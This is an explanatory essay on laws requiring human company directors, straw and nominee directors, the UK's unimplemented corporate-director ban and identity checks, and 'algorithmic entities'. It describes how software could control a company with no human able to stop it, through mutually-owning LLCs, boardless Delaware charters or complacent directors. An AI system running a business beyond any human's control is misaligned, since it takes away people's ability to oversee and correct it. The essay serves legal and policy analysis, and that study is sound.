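# Human-director requirements for companies and the problem of straw directors

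## What is a company director, and why would the law insist on a human one?

A company director is a person who holds the office of managing a company, or overseeing those who manage it, and who owes the company legal duties. Many countries have a human-director requirement, a rule that at least one director must be a human being, or "natural person" in legal terms. The rule has drawn new interest now that software can run a business. Some people see it as a way to keep companies under human control, while others expect companies to hire someone who will sign off on whatever the software decides.

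### How a company acts

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki counts corporations, partnerships, trusts and government agencies as legal persons, but not ships, animals or trees. Treating a business as if it were an individual is convenient because every kind of organisation would otherwise need its own procedure for going to court or buying a building. But a company cannot physically sign a lease, so someone has to sign for it, and the law has to specify whose signature counts as the company's.

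Company law divides the work among members, directors and officers. The members own the company, and in a company with shares they are the shareholders. They vote on a few large matters and otherwise leave the business to the directors, who sit together as a board. Officers, such as a chief executive or a head of finance, run the company day to day under the board's authority. In a very small company, one person may fill all three roles.

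*Corporate Directors in the United Kingdom* (Bainbridge, 2017) describes a board that makes some decisions itself, such as the terms of a merger, gives managers advice and contacts, and monitors their performance. Bainbridge treats monitoring, which includes the power to hire and dismiss managers, as the chief function. Directors do less managing than their title suggests, and most of the time they are judging proposals that somebody else has drawn up.

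Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, the members can remove a director by ordinary resolution, a simple majority vote, at a meeting where the director can speak. A director can therefore lose the job for refusing the majority owner, even if the law supports the refusal.

Since a company is a legal person, it can also fill positions that humans fill. One company can own another, and chains of ownership can run through several countries. In some legal systems, a company can be a director of another company. The Companies Act 2006, as Parliament passed it, allowed any legal person to be a director as long as at least one director was human.

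### Corporate, nominee and straw directors

Suppose a larger firm, Harbour Foods, owns all the shares in a small bakery company and is also listed on the public register as one of its directors. Harbour Foods is then a corporate director. A human still has to speak for it at meetings, but it can send one employee in March and a different one in June. Corporate groups have ordinary reasons for doing this. BIS's *Scope of exceptions to the prohibition of corporate directors* (2014), a consultation by what was then the UK's business department, mentions lower costs in signing documents and attending meetings. Bainbridge argues that a firm may even do the job better than an individual, since it brings several people's knowledge and working hours to one board seat.

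Suppose an investment fund buys a third of the bakery, and the deal lets it choose one director. It picks Ana, one of its employees. She reads the accounts, questions the price of flour and votes. Ana is a nominee director, meaning she holds the office to represent somebody else. This is a legitimate arrangement, and venture capitalists, joint-venture partners, government agencies and labour unions all place people on boards. The UK government's *Transparency & Trust*, a 2013 discussion paper, treats such nominees as part of normal business so long as they really take part in running the company.

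UK law gives nominees no separate status, so Ana owes the bakery the same duties as every other director, including reasonable care, skill and diligence. But the fund expects her to look after its interests. LoPucki cites several commentators who find these demands inconsistent, and thinks directors like Ana have learned to serve their sponsors while credibly claiming loyalty to the whole company.

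Writers also disagree about how much obedience the word "nominee" implies. LoPucki notes that some use it for any director who represents a particular group, and others only for directors who agree to do whatever somebody tells them. The definition from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, is closer to the second sense. Nevis FSRC's *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), which relays the definition to companies in that Caribbean jurisdiction, describes a nominee as someone who performs a director's functions on behalf of a "nominator" and subject to the nominator's direct or indirect instructions. The broader sense is more useful here because it distinguishes Ana from people who do nothing at all.

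Those people are straw directors. Suppose the bakery's owner wants to keep her name off the register and pays Tom, a retired neighbour, to be the director. Tom signs what arrives in the post. He has never seen the accounts and wouldn't know what to look for in them. He is a director in name only and exercises no judgement. The bakery's owner is the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, whoever appears on the register. If Tom is accustomed to following her instructions, she is also a shadow director under UK law.

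Nobody can tell Ana from Tom on paper, because they differ in what they do after the appointment, which a register of names doesn't record. In 2013 the UK government acknowledged that Companies House, the country's company registrar, held no figures on nominees because the law did not classify them separately. It also pointed out that a company's one compulsory human director could be a nominee.

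### A company with no human inside

All of these arrangements involve a human, even if it is the wrong one. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the law professor Shawn Bayern (2014) argued that American law might not need one. Bitcoin had let software receive and spend money without a bank account in anyone's name, so a program that ran a network of vending machines could, for instance, pay people to install and refill them. The program lacked legal standing, but a limited liability company, or LLC, could supply it. An LLC is an American business form whose owners set most of the internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the steps. A founder creates an LLC with herself as the only member, has it adopt an operating agreement that binds it to the software's decisions, transfers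 the equipment to it, and then leaves. A model statute that several states have adopted would dissolve the LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern noticed that this rule is missing from the statute's list of provisions that an operating agreement cannot override, so a founder could apparently switch it off. Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, objected that courts would never let a company carry on after its last member had left. Bayern answered that the founder could set up two LLCs and make each the sole member of the other, so that neither is ever without a member.

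Bayern thought such businesses could be useful, partly because a vending-machine network with no owner need not make a profit and might charge less. LoPucki thought them dangerous and called them algorithmic entities, meaning legal entities controlled by software that no human has both the right and the ability to control. Bayern thought removing the human changes little, because software can already do most things in law with the help of one willing person or company. LoPucki replied that even a thoroughly immoral human controller has limits that software may lack. The state can threaten a human with prison, and friends and relatives can apply pressure. Someone who wants a second human-run company also needs another trustworthy human or the same one again, whereas a program can be copied at once and, in some places, given a new company within the hour. LoPucki expected algorithmic entities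 to do best in crime, where these advantages matter most. This forecast is based on incentives and assumes that whoever launches the software will not build in restraints.

A human-director requirement puts a person back into the company, but it doesn't necessarily resolve LoPucki's worry, because his definition of an algorithmic entity covers more than companies with no humans in them. Suppose software controls the shares in the bakery, tells Tom what to sign and replaces him if he refuses. LoPucki would still call the bakery an algorithmic entity, because Tom has neither the right nor the ability to control the software. This also complicates Bayern's point about the willing collaborator. A collaborator who might refuse can restrain the software, but Tom is a collaborator who can't, because the software would replace him.

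### Four things a human director might be for

Whether the requirement works depends on its purpose. It might be meant to ensure that a company has someone who can be found, someone who can be punished, someone who understands its decisions, or someone who can stop them. These purposes are easy to confuse because a good director serves all four, but Tom serves two at most.

Governments have written mainly about finding and punishing wrongdoers, and a named human director gives a creditor or detective a person to start with. The Hong Kong Companies Registry's *Corporate Directorship* (2008), a consultation on whether to abolish corporate directors, repeats an official law-reform committee's complaint that a corporate director acts through a delegate who can change from time to time. This makes it hard for outsiders to learn who was responsible for the company's conduct. The UK government described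 worse cases, in which the corporate director had itself gone out of business or was one layer in a stack of companies spread over several countries. About a quarter of the corporate directors of UK companies were foreign companies.

Requiring a human director gives the law someone to hold accountable. The delegate who speaks for a corporate director is not personally a director and owes the company no director's duties, so the Hong Kong committee reasoned that it is difficult to hold him liable. According to the Hong Kong Companies Registry, the British Parliament made its 2006 rule out of the same concern, because it wanted somebody who could, if necessary, answer for the company's actions. A company can be fined, but only a human can go to prison, and in the UK a person can also be banned from managing companies for up to 15 years. The Institute of Directors, a British professional body,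 told BIS that a director should normally be the accountable "human face" of a company. LoPucki compared foreign laws, and most of those that require human representatives seemed to him to secure someone to hold accountable, not to give that person independent control.

Ensuring that directors understand the company's decisions is a more demanding aim. If the main job of a board is to judge other people's proposals, as Bainbridge says, then a director who can't follow why the bakery is borrowing money can't do the job, however honest she is. The duty of care, skill and diligence supports this aim much more than the British rules on appointing directors, which set a minimum age of 16 but no test of knowledge. Any failure of understanding therefore comes to light afterwards, if somebody sues or investigates.

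A director may understand a decision and still be unable to stop it. She needs the authority to refuse and the chance to use it before any money leaves the company's account. She also needs to remain in office after refusing, which is doubtful if the majority owner can vote her out. If software makes the payments, she needs a practical way to halt it too, because a board resolution does not by itself stop a program.

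Punishment can arguably bring about the rest, because a director who may be ruined by what the company does has a strong reason to learn what it is doing and to refuse when she objects. This is plausible for Ana but much less so for Tom, because the threat only works on someone who notices the risk and can act on it. Tom may ask for a higher fee, or never think about the risk. Even if the police then found him and a court convicted him, the bakery would carry on with another retired neighbour as its director.

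The problem can also arise without people like Tom. In *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, a short article on his work with Bayern and others, Thomas Burri raised the possibility that software would gain influence over sincere board members. He wrote that its "sheer usefulness could dull humans and make them complacent", leaving it in charge of the company in practice, even though nobody had meant to appoint a straw director. Suppose Ana reads every recommendation closely in her first year, finds that the software is nearly always right, and by her third year is approving its recommendations between other meetings. The register still shows a human director with the same duties and power to refuse as on the day she joined, but she may no longer be in control.

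## Which countries require a human director or member, and what must that person do?

Some laws require no human anywhere in a business, while others allow only humans on its board. The requirement depends largely on the legal form a founder picks, because a country can have a strict rule for companies and a loose one for partnerships.

### From no human to humans only

The loosest laws require only that a business have an owner, which can be another company. Under the Cayman Islands' *Limited Liability Companies Act (2025 Revision)* (2025), an LLC must "at all times have at least one member". The members can manage the LLC themselves, and a member can be a company, so a founder can comply without naming a human. The UK's limited liability partnership (LLP), which combines a company's separate legal personality with a partnership's freedom to organise itself, is about as loose. Bayern, Burri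 and colleagues point out in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that an LLP needs two members but no board, and that both members can be companies. A British company that serves as a member needs a human director of its own, but a Cayman LLC in the same role would not.

Ras Al Khaimah, one of the United Arab Emirates, has a rule much like the UK's requirement of one human director per company. RAK ICC's *Types of Company* (2021), a leaflet from the emirate's company registry, states that a company may have corporate directors if it has "at least one natural person as a director". Such a rule doesn't give the human director control of the board because, as LoPucki noted of the British version, an owner can appoint two corporate directors to outvote her.

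Other countries do not allow companies to be directors at all. In Germany, "only a natural person of full legal capacity" can be a director of a GmbH, the country's usual private company. Swiss law allows only humans on the governing bodies of companies and foundations. Jung (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Management of Stock Corporations*, reports that only humans can sit on the boards of stock corporations in Germany, Switzerland and Hungary, but that a company can be a director in France. Bayern and colleagues mention that the German rule for GmbHs has been challenged on constitutional grounds, although Germany's Constitutional Court had decided in 2016 that a similar provision did not violate the rights of legal persons.

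As a compromise, some countries let a company hold the office but require a named human to act for it. A company that manages a Japanese LLC must appoint someone to carry out its duties, and if it also represents the LLC, that person's name goes on the register. This is stricter than letting the company send different employees at different times. In India, an LLP made up entirely of companies must have "at least two individuals" as its designated partners, who may be the companies' nominees.

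Some countries require a director who lives there. Singapore's rule, as LoPucki quoted it in 2018, requires "at least one director who is ordinarily resident in Singapore". *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* (Jain, 2026) describes several requirements that Indian companies, unlike Indian LLPs, must meet at once. The board must consist "only of individuals", one director must be resident in India for 182 days, and directors must obtain an identification number through an electronic check linked to Aadhaar, the national identity system. A residence rule makes it easier for local courts to reach the director, but it doesn't require her to know any more about the business.

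Requirements for a human member are much harder to find. LoPucki compared eight jurisdictions and found that all of them required members but let companies fill that role. Bayern and colleagues disagree about Germany, where they think a GmbH must have at least one human member. But the provision they quote requires only "one person or several persons", and a company is legally a person. LoPucki's reading fits ordinary practice better, since German corporate groups routinely own their subsidiaries through GmbHs.

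### Eight jurisdictions in 2018 and since

LoPucki chose his eight jurisdictions for their geographical spread and their different attitudes to selling company registrations to foreigners. The Cayman Islands, Ras Al Khaimah and Switzerland sold registrations mainly to foreigners, while Germany required a company to have its real seat in the country. In each jurisdiction, he looked at the most commonly registered forms and reported the one most favorable to algorithmic entities. His table therefore shows the easiest common route into each legal system, which may be much easier than the typical one.

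He compared the jurisdictions on four points. All eight required members. The UK and Switzerland prohibited two companies from owning each other, and Ras Al Khaimah had a weak prohibition. Every jurisdiction except the Cayman Islands collected at least some owners' names. The table below gives his answers on the fourth point, whether an algorithmic entity would have to manage through humans, from the most hospitable jurisdiction to the least.

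| Jurisdiction and form | Humans required, according to LoPucki (2018) | Change since |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Still none, but the first members' names are now open to inspection |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company | None | A new form has replaced it, with at least one human director |
| UK company | One director | Still one, now with identity verification |
| Chinese LLC | One director and one supervisor | A small company can drop the supervisor |
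| German GmbH | One director | None known |
| Japanese LLC | One representative | None known |
| Indian LLP | Two designated partners | None known |
| Swiss LLC | One managing director | None known |

LoPucki's entry for Ras Al Khaimah relied on regulations from 2006 and was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. According to RAK ICC's *New Incorporation*, the emirate's older offshore companies had until 31 December 2017 to re-register under the new registry, after which re-registration would be automatic. The new form requires a human director, so it belongs beside the British company in the table.

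The Cayman Islands now require a founder to give the registrar the names and addresses of the first members, which anyone can inspect for fifty dollars. Since a member can be a company, an inspection may reveal only the name of another company. An LLC must also have a registered office in the islands, which only a licensed firm can provide, so an investigator has a regulated business to approach even if no human manages the LLC.

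The British entry may make the UK look stricter than it was, because an LLP needed no human member or director. Parliament passed a law in 2015 to ban corporate directors, with exceptions, but the ban was not in force when LoPucki wrote.

### What the required human has to do

In five of the eight jurisdictions (China, Germany, Japan, India and Switzerland), a company that controls one of these entities must act through a human. LoPucki's main finding was that such laws are meant to provide someone to hold accountable rather than someone with independent control. Switzerland and China were exceptions.

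LoPucki's example of the usual pattern is the Indian LLP. The statute makes its designated partners responsible for doing whatever the LLP must do to comply with the act, including "filing of any document, return, statement", and liable for the penalties if the LLP breaks those rules. He calls these duties ministerial, meaning they involve carrying out set tasks without exercising judgement.

Suppose two companies form an Indian LLP to run a bakery and nominate Tom as one of the designated partners. Tom must make sure the annual return is filed and is liable for the penalty if it isn't. The LLP Act doesn't require anyone to consult him before the bakery borrows money or signs a lease, though the partners' agreement can give him more to do. The agreement also governs how he leaves the post, so the companies that write it can make him easy to replace. A straw director could do this job properly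 because it requires no opinion about the business.

The finding is less convincing for company directors. Jain argues that an Indian company director's duties, such as acting in good faith and exercising independent judgement, presuppose a mind that deliberates for itself. India thus requires judgement from company directors but mostly paperwork from the designated partners of an LLP. LoPucki looked for the most hospitable form in each country, so his method selects rules like those for LLPs. His table is therefore a good guide to what a founder looking for a figurehead would choose, but not to what the average director must do.

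China was an exception because it required a second human to oversee the director. Under the law that LoPucki read, a small LLC needed a supervisor as well as a director. The supervisor could check the company's finances and monitor the director's conduct, and could not also be a director or senior manager.

The People's Republic of China (2023) has since revised its Company Law, effective 1 July 2024, and the exception is now much weaker. A company that is small or has few shareholders can do without a supervisor if all the shareholders agree. Any LLC can instead give the supervisors' powers to an audit committee of its directors. A small company can also replace its board with a single director, who may also be the manager. If Harbour Foods were the only shareholder of a small Chinese bakery company, it could remove the supervisor on its own, and the company would then need one human instead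 of the two LoPucki counted.

Under the revised law, a controlling shareholder or "actual controller" who runs the company's affairs without being a director also owes it a director's duties of loyalty and diligence. A controller of either kind who instructs a director to do something that damages the company is liable together with that director. These provisions give a creditor or a court more people to pursue, but they don't make the director more independent. In small companies, at least, Chinese law now looks closer to the pattern LoPucki found elsewhere.

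The Swiss exception is stronger. The managing directors of a Swiss LLC have "inalienable and irrevocable duties", including the company's overall management. Directors of a Swiss stock corporation have similar duties. They can delegate daily management to other people or a management company, and if they do so properly, they are liable only for how they chose, instructed and monitored whoever took over. Bayern and colleagues thought Swiss courts might refuse this protection to directors who delegated to software. Such directors could then be liable for the software's decisions as if they had made them themselves.

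That gives a director good reason to pay attention, but it isn't a complete safeguard. The same authors thought that software could in practice take even the decisions reserved for a director, if someone was willing to hold the office on those terms. A shareholder might find such a person by promising to cover any claims against the director.

Neither exception protects a human who says no from being removed. In Switzerland, members can at any time remove the managing directors they appointed. In China, shareholders can remove a director by a resolution that takes effect the day it passes, although she can claim compensation if there was no justifiable reason. The three-year terms of Chinese supervisors may offer little protection. LoPucki thought these terms made supervisors harder to remove, but the current law lists "electing and replacing directors and supervisors" among the shareholders'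 powers.

### Delaware's rule and the way around it

American law appears to require human directors. Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* provides for a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, reads American corporate law in general as requiring a human board, and argues that legislatures should let corporations appoint AI directors as well as humans. Bayern thought the rule made an autonomous corporation impossible.

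LoPucki reached a different conclusion because of section 141(a), which places every corporation under the management or direction of a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the certificate of incorporation. The certificate, often called the charter, is the document a founder files to create the corporation. If it provides for another arrangement, the board's powers and duties go to the "person or persons" it names. On this reading, a founder can use section 141(a) to form a corporation without a board, so the rules in section 141(b) on who can sit on a board would not apply. Several corporate-law scholars, including Bainbridge, had already read section 141(a) as allowing a corporation with no board.

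To test this, LoPucki formed a Delaware corporation called BA 230 Corporation. Its 2016 certificate provided that it "shall not have a board of directors" and that BA 230 LLC would manage it instead. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter. LoPucki concluded from the statute's wording, the other scholars' opinions and this result that no human has to take part in managing a Delaware corporation.

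LoPucki described how to set up two corporations with no humans in either. Each corporation's charter names the other as its manager. The subsidiary issues all its shares to the parent, and the parent issues none. A few courts have treated the founders of a corporation without shares as its owners, so a human founder could be treated as the parent's owner. To avoid this, LoPucki proposed using a company as the founder, having it renounce any claim to ownership, and then dissolving it.

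Corporations in other states may have a similar option. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state legislation, shareholders can agree to eliminate the board, and a sole shareholder can do so alone. Whoever receives the board's powers also takes on the directors' liability, so there is still someone to sue, but it may be another company with no money. LoPucki expected corporations without boards to have trouble selling shares to the public, so the method is mainly useful to private businesses.

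Software still cannot take the board's place directly. Section 141(a) gives the board's powers to a person, and software is not a legal person, so it would have to act through an LLC or another entity. Daeenabi's proposal would therefore change the law even if LoPucki is right, as would Delaware's 2026 draft bill, which provides for a company managed by an AI agent.

The BA 230 test is also limited evidence. It shows that the filing office registered a corporation without a board, but not that a court would uphold the arrangement. Nobody challenged LoPucki's reading of section 141(a) before a judge by arguing that the section only allows a charter to adjust a board's role. A creditor or a disappointed buyer might make that argument years later, when a contract or a large debt depended on it. The test also did not put software in charge, since the certificate named only an LLC as manager.

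Some registries give their certificates more weight. In the Cayman Islands, a certificate of registration is "conclusive evidence" that an LLC has met the act's requirements for formation and registration. But it doesn't show who controls the LLC afterwards or whether they do so lawfully.

A lawyer might closely examine a corporation like BA 230 before any judge does. Before a merger or a major sale of assets, the other side usually wants a letter from the corporation's lawyers confirming that the corporation has properly authorised the deal. LoPucki thought the charter and the managing company's written consents would be enough to support such a letter, but a cautious lawyer might prefer to see a court decision first.

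## What did the UK's 2015 and 2023 reforms change, and what is in force?

Parliament voted in 2015 to ban corporate directors, but the ban had not taken effect by December 2026. A British company must have at least one human director, as the Companies Act 2006 already required, but its other directors can be companies. The main change so far is that the human director must prove their identity.

The ban and the identity check are both amendments to the 2006 act, which now contains some sections that apply and others that don't.

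| Section of the Companies Act 2006 | Effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | Every company needs at least one human director | In force |
| 156A | Only humans can be directors, and any other appointment is void | Not in force |
| 156B | Ministers can make exceptions to section 156A | In force since 4 March 2024 |
| 156C | Existing corporate directors lose office 12 months after the ban starts | Not in force |
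| 167M | No individual can act as a director before verifying their identity | In force since 18 November 2025 |

### The case for a ban and the case against

Before the Companies Act 2006, a company's directors could all be other companies. A supplier who looked up a bakery's directors might find two companies, each with two more companies as its directors. Section 155 of the act requires every company to have at least one human director.

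At the G8 summit in June 2013, the UK promised to make it clearer who owns and controls companies, and a month later the government proposed that all directors should be human. According to BEIS's 2020 consultation, *Corporate Transparency and Register Reform*, ministers then concluded that directors should normally be individuals but accepted that some businesses had good reasons for using companies as directors.

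The evidence of harm came largely from investigators. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud, told BIS that corporate directors probably helped to conceal crime in about a quarter of its cases. This estimate doesn't show how many of those crimes an all-human board would have prevented. BEIS's *Exceptions to prohibition of corporate directors set out in the SBEE Act* (2022), an assessment of the ban's costs and benefits, also cites a World Bank review of 213 major corruption cases. In 150 of them, at least one company or similar entity helped hide who owned the money, and 26 cases involved British entities. But the review covered entities whether or not they had corporate directors, so it supports identifying owners more directly than it supports the ban.

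Businesses objected for practical reasons. A corporate director can send different employees to different meetings and replace one who changes jobs without registering a new appointment.

These savings matter most in large groups. BIS put the number of subsidiaries of companies on London's main stock market at about 51,000, probably an overestimate because it includes holdings as small as 1%. One group had 81 subsidiaries in 36 countries. Some subsidiaries are dormant companies that only hold an asset, and finding a human director for each takes work and has little obvious benefit.

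Still, a ban would have affected few companies. In 2013 about 38,000 companies, or 1.2% of the total, had corporate directors. In a survey of 55 of them, 31% saw no advantage in the arrangement and another 11% didn't know what the advantages were. The sample is small, but it suggests that a ban was unlikely to cause serious disruption outside the large groups.

BIS was also reluctant to exempt every group of companies. A fraudster can create a group by registering a second company, so a general exemption would have encouraged people to add layers of companies. BIS saw no case for exempting small private companies either, because the shell companies that criminals use are nearly always small.

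### What Parliament passed in 2015

Section 87 of the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 sets out the ban in three new sections for the Companies Act.

Section 156A of the *Companies Act 2006* would allow only natural persons to become directors. If the bakery appointed Harbour Foods after the ban took effect, and no exception applied, the appointment would be void and Harbour Foods would not become a director. Both companies, and any of their officers who were at fault, would commit an offence and could be fined. A shadow director counts as an officer for this offence, so an owner who arranged the appointment without holding any office could also be fined.

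If Harbour Foods acted as a director despite the void appointment, it would still face any liability that the law attaches to doing so. The section also allows a human to hold a directorship by virtue of another office. For example, a bishop who is a "corporation sole", a legal person consisting of one office-holder, could still be a director.

Section 156B lets the responsible minister make exceptions through regulations. BIS intended that a company using an exception would still need at least one human director.

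Section 156C would give companies that already have corporate directors 12 months to adjust. After that, any corporate director outside the exceptions would automatically cease to be a director. The grace period would not apply to new appointments.

### Eight years of deciding on the exceptions

The government didn't want to start the ban before it had settled the exceptions. In November 2014, BIS had suggested a list of businesses that might qualify, including companies on stock markets, large groups, some charities and the corporate trustees of pension funds. The 41 responses it received proposed seven more categories, including property management companies, life insurers and investors with small stakes in start-ups. Officials worried that the list would keep growing until it was too hard to follow.

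In March 2015, the government therefore proposed a general test. A company could be a director if all its own directors were human and its home country put their details on a public register. Of 58 respondents, 45 thought this struck the right balance. Even so, over the following years ministers brought dozens of other sections of the 2015 act into force but not the ban.

In December 2020, BEIS proposed a stricter test, under which the corporate director's own directors would also have to verify their identities. It planned to treat British and foreign companies alike, but by February 2022 it had decided to exclude foreign companies because Companies House has little information about them.

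Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, an outline timetable last updated in August 2026, sets out the current plan. Harbour Foods could be a director of the bakery if it was a UK entity with legal personality and all its directors were humans with verified identities. Once Harbour Foods joined the bakery's board, the bakery could not be a director of a third company, because its own board would no longer be all human. The 2020 consultation also proposed that the bakery confirm every year that Harbour Foods still had no corporate directors.

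An investigator would then never be more than one step away from a full list of verified humans, but the people on it might not be the ones who represent Harbour Foods at the bakery's meetings. The government wanted to preserve a company's freedom to send whichever employee suits the agenda, the same freedom that troubled the Hong Kong law-reform committee. In Spain, according to BEIS, a corporate director must appoint one individual as its permanent representative, and that person is liable alongside it. The Spanish approach wasn't among the four options compared in the British assessment, which ranged from doing nothing to a ban without exceptions.

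The exception is also generous. BEIS counted about 31,200 companies with at least one corporate director in records from March 2020 and estimated that 62% of them could keep the arrangement. Most of the rest would fail because their corporate director was foreign, or was assumed to be foreign because Companies House had no record of it. About 2,000 would fail because their British corporate director had a corporate director of its own. The ban would therefore mostly remove foreign companies from British boards.

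BEIS put the cost of this version at £7.5 million over ten years, against £16.8 million for a ban without exceptions. It didn't estimate how much crime either version would prevent. It calculated that the ban would pay for itself if it led to a 0.02% cut in the cost of law enforcement and financial regulation, which was roughly £6 billion a year. That is a small reduction, but BEIS had no measurement showing that the ban would achieve it.

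The ban may have had some effect even though it has never come into force. Between June 2013 and March 2020, the number of board seats that corporate directors held in British companies fell from 47,200 to 36,700. When BEIS asked why, two law firms and an academic suggested that companies had been preparing for the ban or had become unsure whether their appointments would stay valid. The cause is uncertain because only a few people answered, and a trade association also pointed to a growing preference for directors with particular skills.

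### Why people think the 2023 act banned corporate directors

The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* did not ban corporate directors, though people often assume it did. The law firm Gateley, in *Directors disqualification and corporate directors*, points out that the act does not contain the restriction and that section 156A is not yet in force. The act's provisions on directors mainly concern people whom a court has disqualified or who haven't verified their identity. Its only direct change on corporate directors was to tidy the wording of section 156C, which was not in force either, to make clear that a corporate director that loses its office remains liable if it carries on acting as a director.

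Several of the 2023 act's reforms began on 4 March 2024, which makes it easy to think the ban on non-human directors began then too. On that day, the Department for Business and Trade's *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* (2024) brought section 87 of the 2015 act into force, but only "for the purpose of bringing into force section 156B". This gave ministers the power to make exceptions to the ban, which did not yet apply. The government's legislation website now prints the ban, section 156A, as part of the Companies Act, with a note giving the date and the words "for specified purposes". A reader who misses the note could think the ban and its penalty are fully in force.

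The government said it would start the ban alongside the 2023 act's other reforms. Companies House now gives dates for most of those reforms, some as late as April 2028, but none for the ban. In September 2026, the law firm Mishcon de Reya still described the timing as "unclear" in *Companies House reform* (2026). Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026), which went to Parliament that June, outlines the legislation the government expected over the following year. The outline covers limited partnerships, overseas owners of British land and the people who file documents, but doesn't mention corporate directors. When the ban starts, companies will have the 12 months that section 156C allows, so existing corporate directors are likely to remain in office until at least the end of 2027.

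### How identity verification works

The 2023 act introduced identity verification. Until then, Companies House had to accept most documents in the proper form and had little power to question a director's name. *Corporate transparency and register reform*, the UK government's 2022 white paper on the change, describes the aim as giving users more confidence that company officers "are who they say they are".

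A director takes the check once, online through the government's One Login service or through an authorised firm, such as an accountant or solicitor under anti-money-laundering supervision. She receives a personal code and links it to each of her directorships. When a company files its confirmation statement, the yearly filing that keeps its register entry up to date, it confirms that its directors have passed the check. People with significant control, the UK's term for the humans who own or control a company, must pass the check too.

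Since 18 November 2025, nobody has been able to form a company with a director whose identity is unverified, or appoint one to an existing board. Directors already in office had to verify their identity by their company's next confirmation statement, which fell due within the following 12 months. The last of these deadlines passed in November 2026.

Under section 167M, a director who acts without verifying her identity commits an offence, as does the company that lets her, but her decisions remain valid. If Ana forgot to verify her identity and then signed a contract for flour, the supplier could still enforce it. This protects outsiders, who would otherwise need to check every signatory. The rule is also much milder than section 156A, which would make the appointment itself void.

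Most companies have complied. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that 88.1% had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statements by 11 November 2026, and a further 11.4% were on the way to compliance or enforcement. In *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), Companies House reports more than 12 million verified appointments and promises that by the end of March 2027 every company will either have met the requirements or be on the way to compliance or enforcement. The 12 million figure counts someone with five directorships five times. The registrar had expected to verify six or seven million people.

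The first punishments were small. According to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026), magistrates fined three directors £80, £166 and £307 in September 2026, plus costs. Two had stayed in office without verifying their identities. The third had verified his but hadn't stopped a colleague from acting while she was unverified.

### What verification cannot show

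That colleague had taken part in board decisions and signed the company's accounts, so she had apparently done more of a director's work than Tom does. Tom would pass the check because he is who he claims to be. The check doesn't cover whether he reads the accounts or whether his instructions on what to sign come from the bakery's owner or from software.

Verification works best against a different kind of fraud, in which a criminal invents a director or uses a stranger's name. Companies House has made more than 75,000 corrections to personal data as a result of the checks. In the week before verification became compulsory, the registrar accepted 18,500 changes of director, 68% more than a year earlier. Over the next four and a half months, applications to dissolve companies rose by 24%. Some of the people behind these changes and applications may have been fronts who wanted to avoid the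 check, but others were probably honest owners closing companies they no longer used, and the published totals don't separate the two.

The Companies House report of June 2026 still lists "front directors" among the common forms of abuse linked to fraud and money laundering. *Cleaning House*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the report, calls them "straw man directors". The report covers the period to March 2026, when many existing directors had not yet reached their verification deadlines, so it doesn't prove that verification has failed. Those deadlines have now passed, but there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear, because front directors can truthfully verify their own identity.

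Verification does make Tom easier to find, and it makes it harder for him to claim later that somebody used his name without permission. It also ties all his directorships to one identity, so if he sits on 200 boards, an investigator no longer has to work out whether 200 entries with slightly different spellings and addresses belong to the same man. That could expose people who lend their names on a large scale, although somebody would still have to look into what they do on those boards.

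Corporate directors are not yet subject to identity verification. In *identity verification and other company law aspects of the economic crime* (2025), DLA Piper expected checks on them to begin later in 2026 or in 2027. Mishcon de Reya expects that a corporate director will eventually have to name a human officer to verify on its behalf, but by September 2026 there was no date for this either. The bakery's board can therefore include one verified human and a foreign company whose own directors nobody in the UK has checked.

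### The gap for limited liability partnerships

A limited liability partnership doesn't need even one human member, because section 155 applies only to companies. In March 2020, BEIS counted about 21,000 LLPs with at least one corporate member. Corporate members held 46,200 positions in LLPs, more than corporate directors held on company boards. The figures don't show how many LLPs had no human member.

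The 2015 ban would not change this. BIS considered requiring every LLP to have at least one individual member but decided against it, because an LLP member is partly like a director and partly like a shareholder. Members invest money, and many investors are companies, so a restriction might have cut off investment. BIS also thought at the time that there was no strong evidence that people were abusing LLPs through corporate members.

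In 2020, BEIS leaned towards applying the same test to LLPs as to companies, so that the main corporate members would need boards made up entirely of people with verified identities. In 2022 the government preferred a lighter rule, under which a corporate member would only have to name one director or managing officer with a verified identity. Companies House would reject a registration that didn't name such a person. The rule would put a person's name on file without giving them any say in the LLP's business.

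Even the lighter rule is not yet in force. Individual members of LLPs have had to verify their identities since November 2025, but corporate members have not. The law firm Freeths expected the checks to extend to corporate members during 2026, "subject to confirmation". An LLP whose members are all companies must still report anyone with significant control over it, but this identifies a person only if someone has that control and it is declared.

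Once the ban begins, an LLP could be a director of a company only if all its members had verified their identities, according to a UK government factsheet on LLPs. It would not have to meet this test to run its own business.

In 2014, BIS promised to review the position of LLPs along with the ban on corporate directors once the ban had been in force for five years. The ban hasn't come into force, so that period hasn't begun. BIS said it would act sooner if "compelling evidence of abuse" emerged. The Companies House report of June 2026 lists abuse of LLPs among the common forms of register misuse, but gives no figures or indication of how often corporate members are involved.

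## Can a company meet the requirement while software makes its decisions?

A British company can have a human director and still do whatever a program decides. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a human on the board, but it doesn't give that human a veto or protect her from dismissal.

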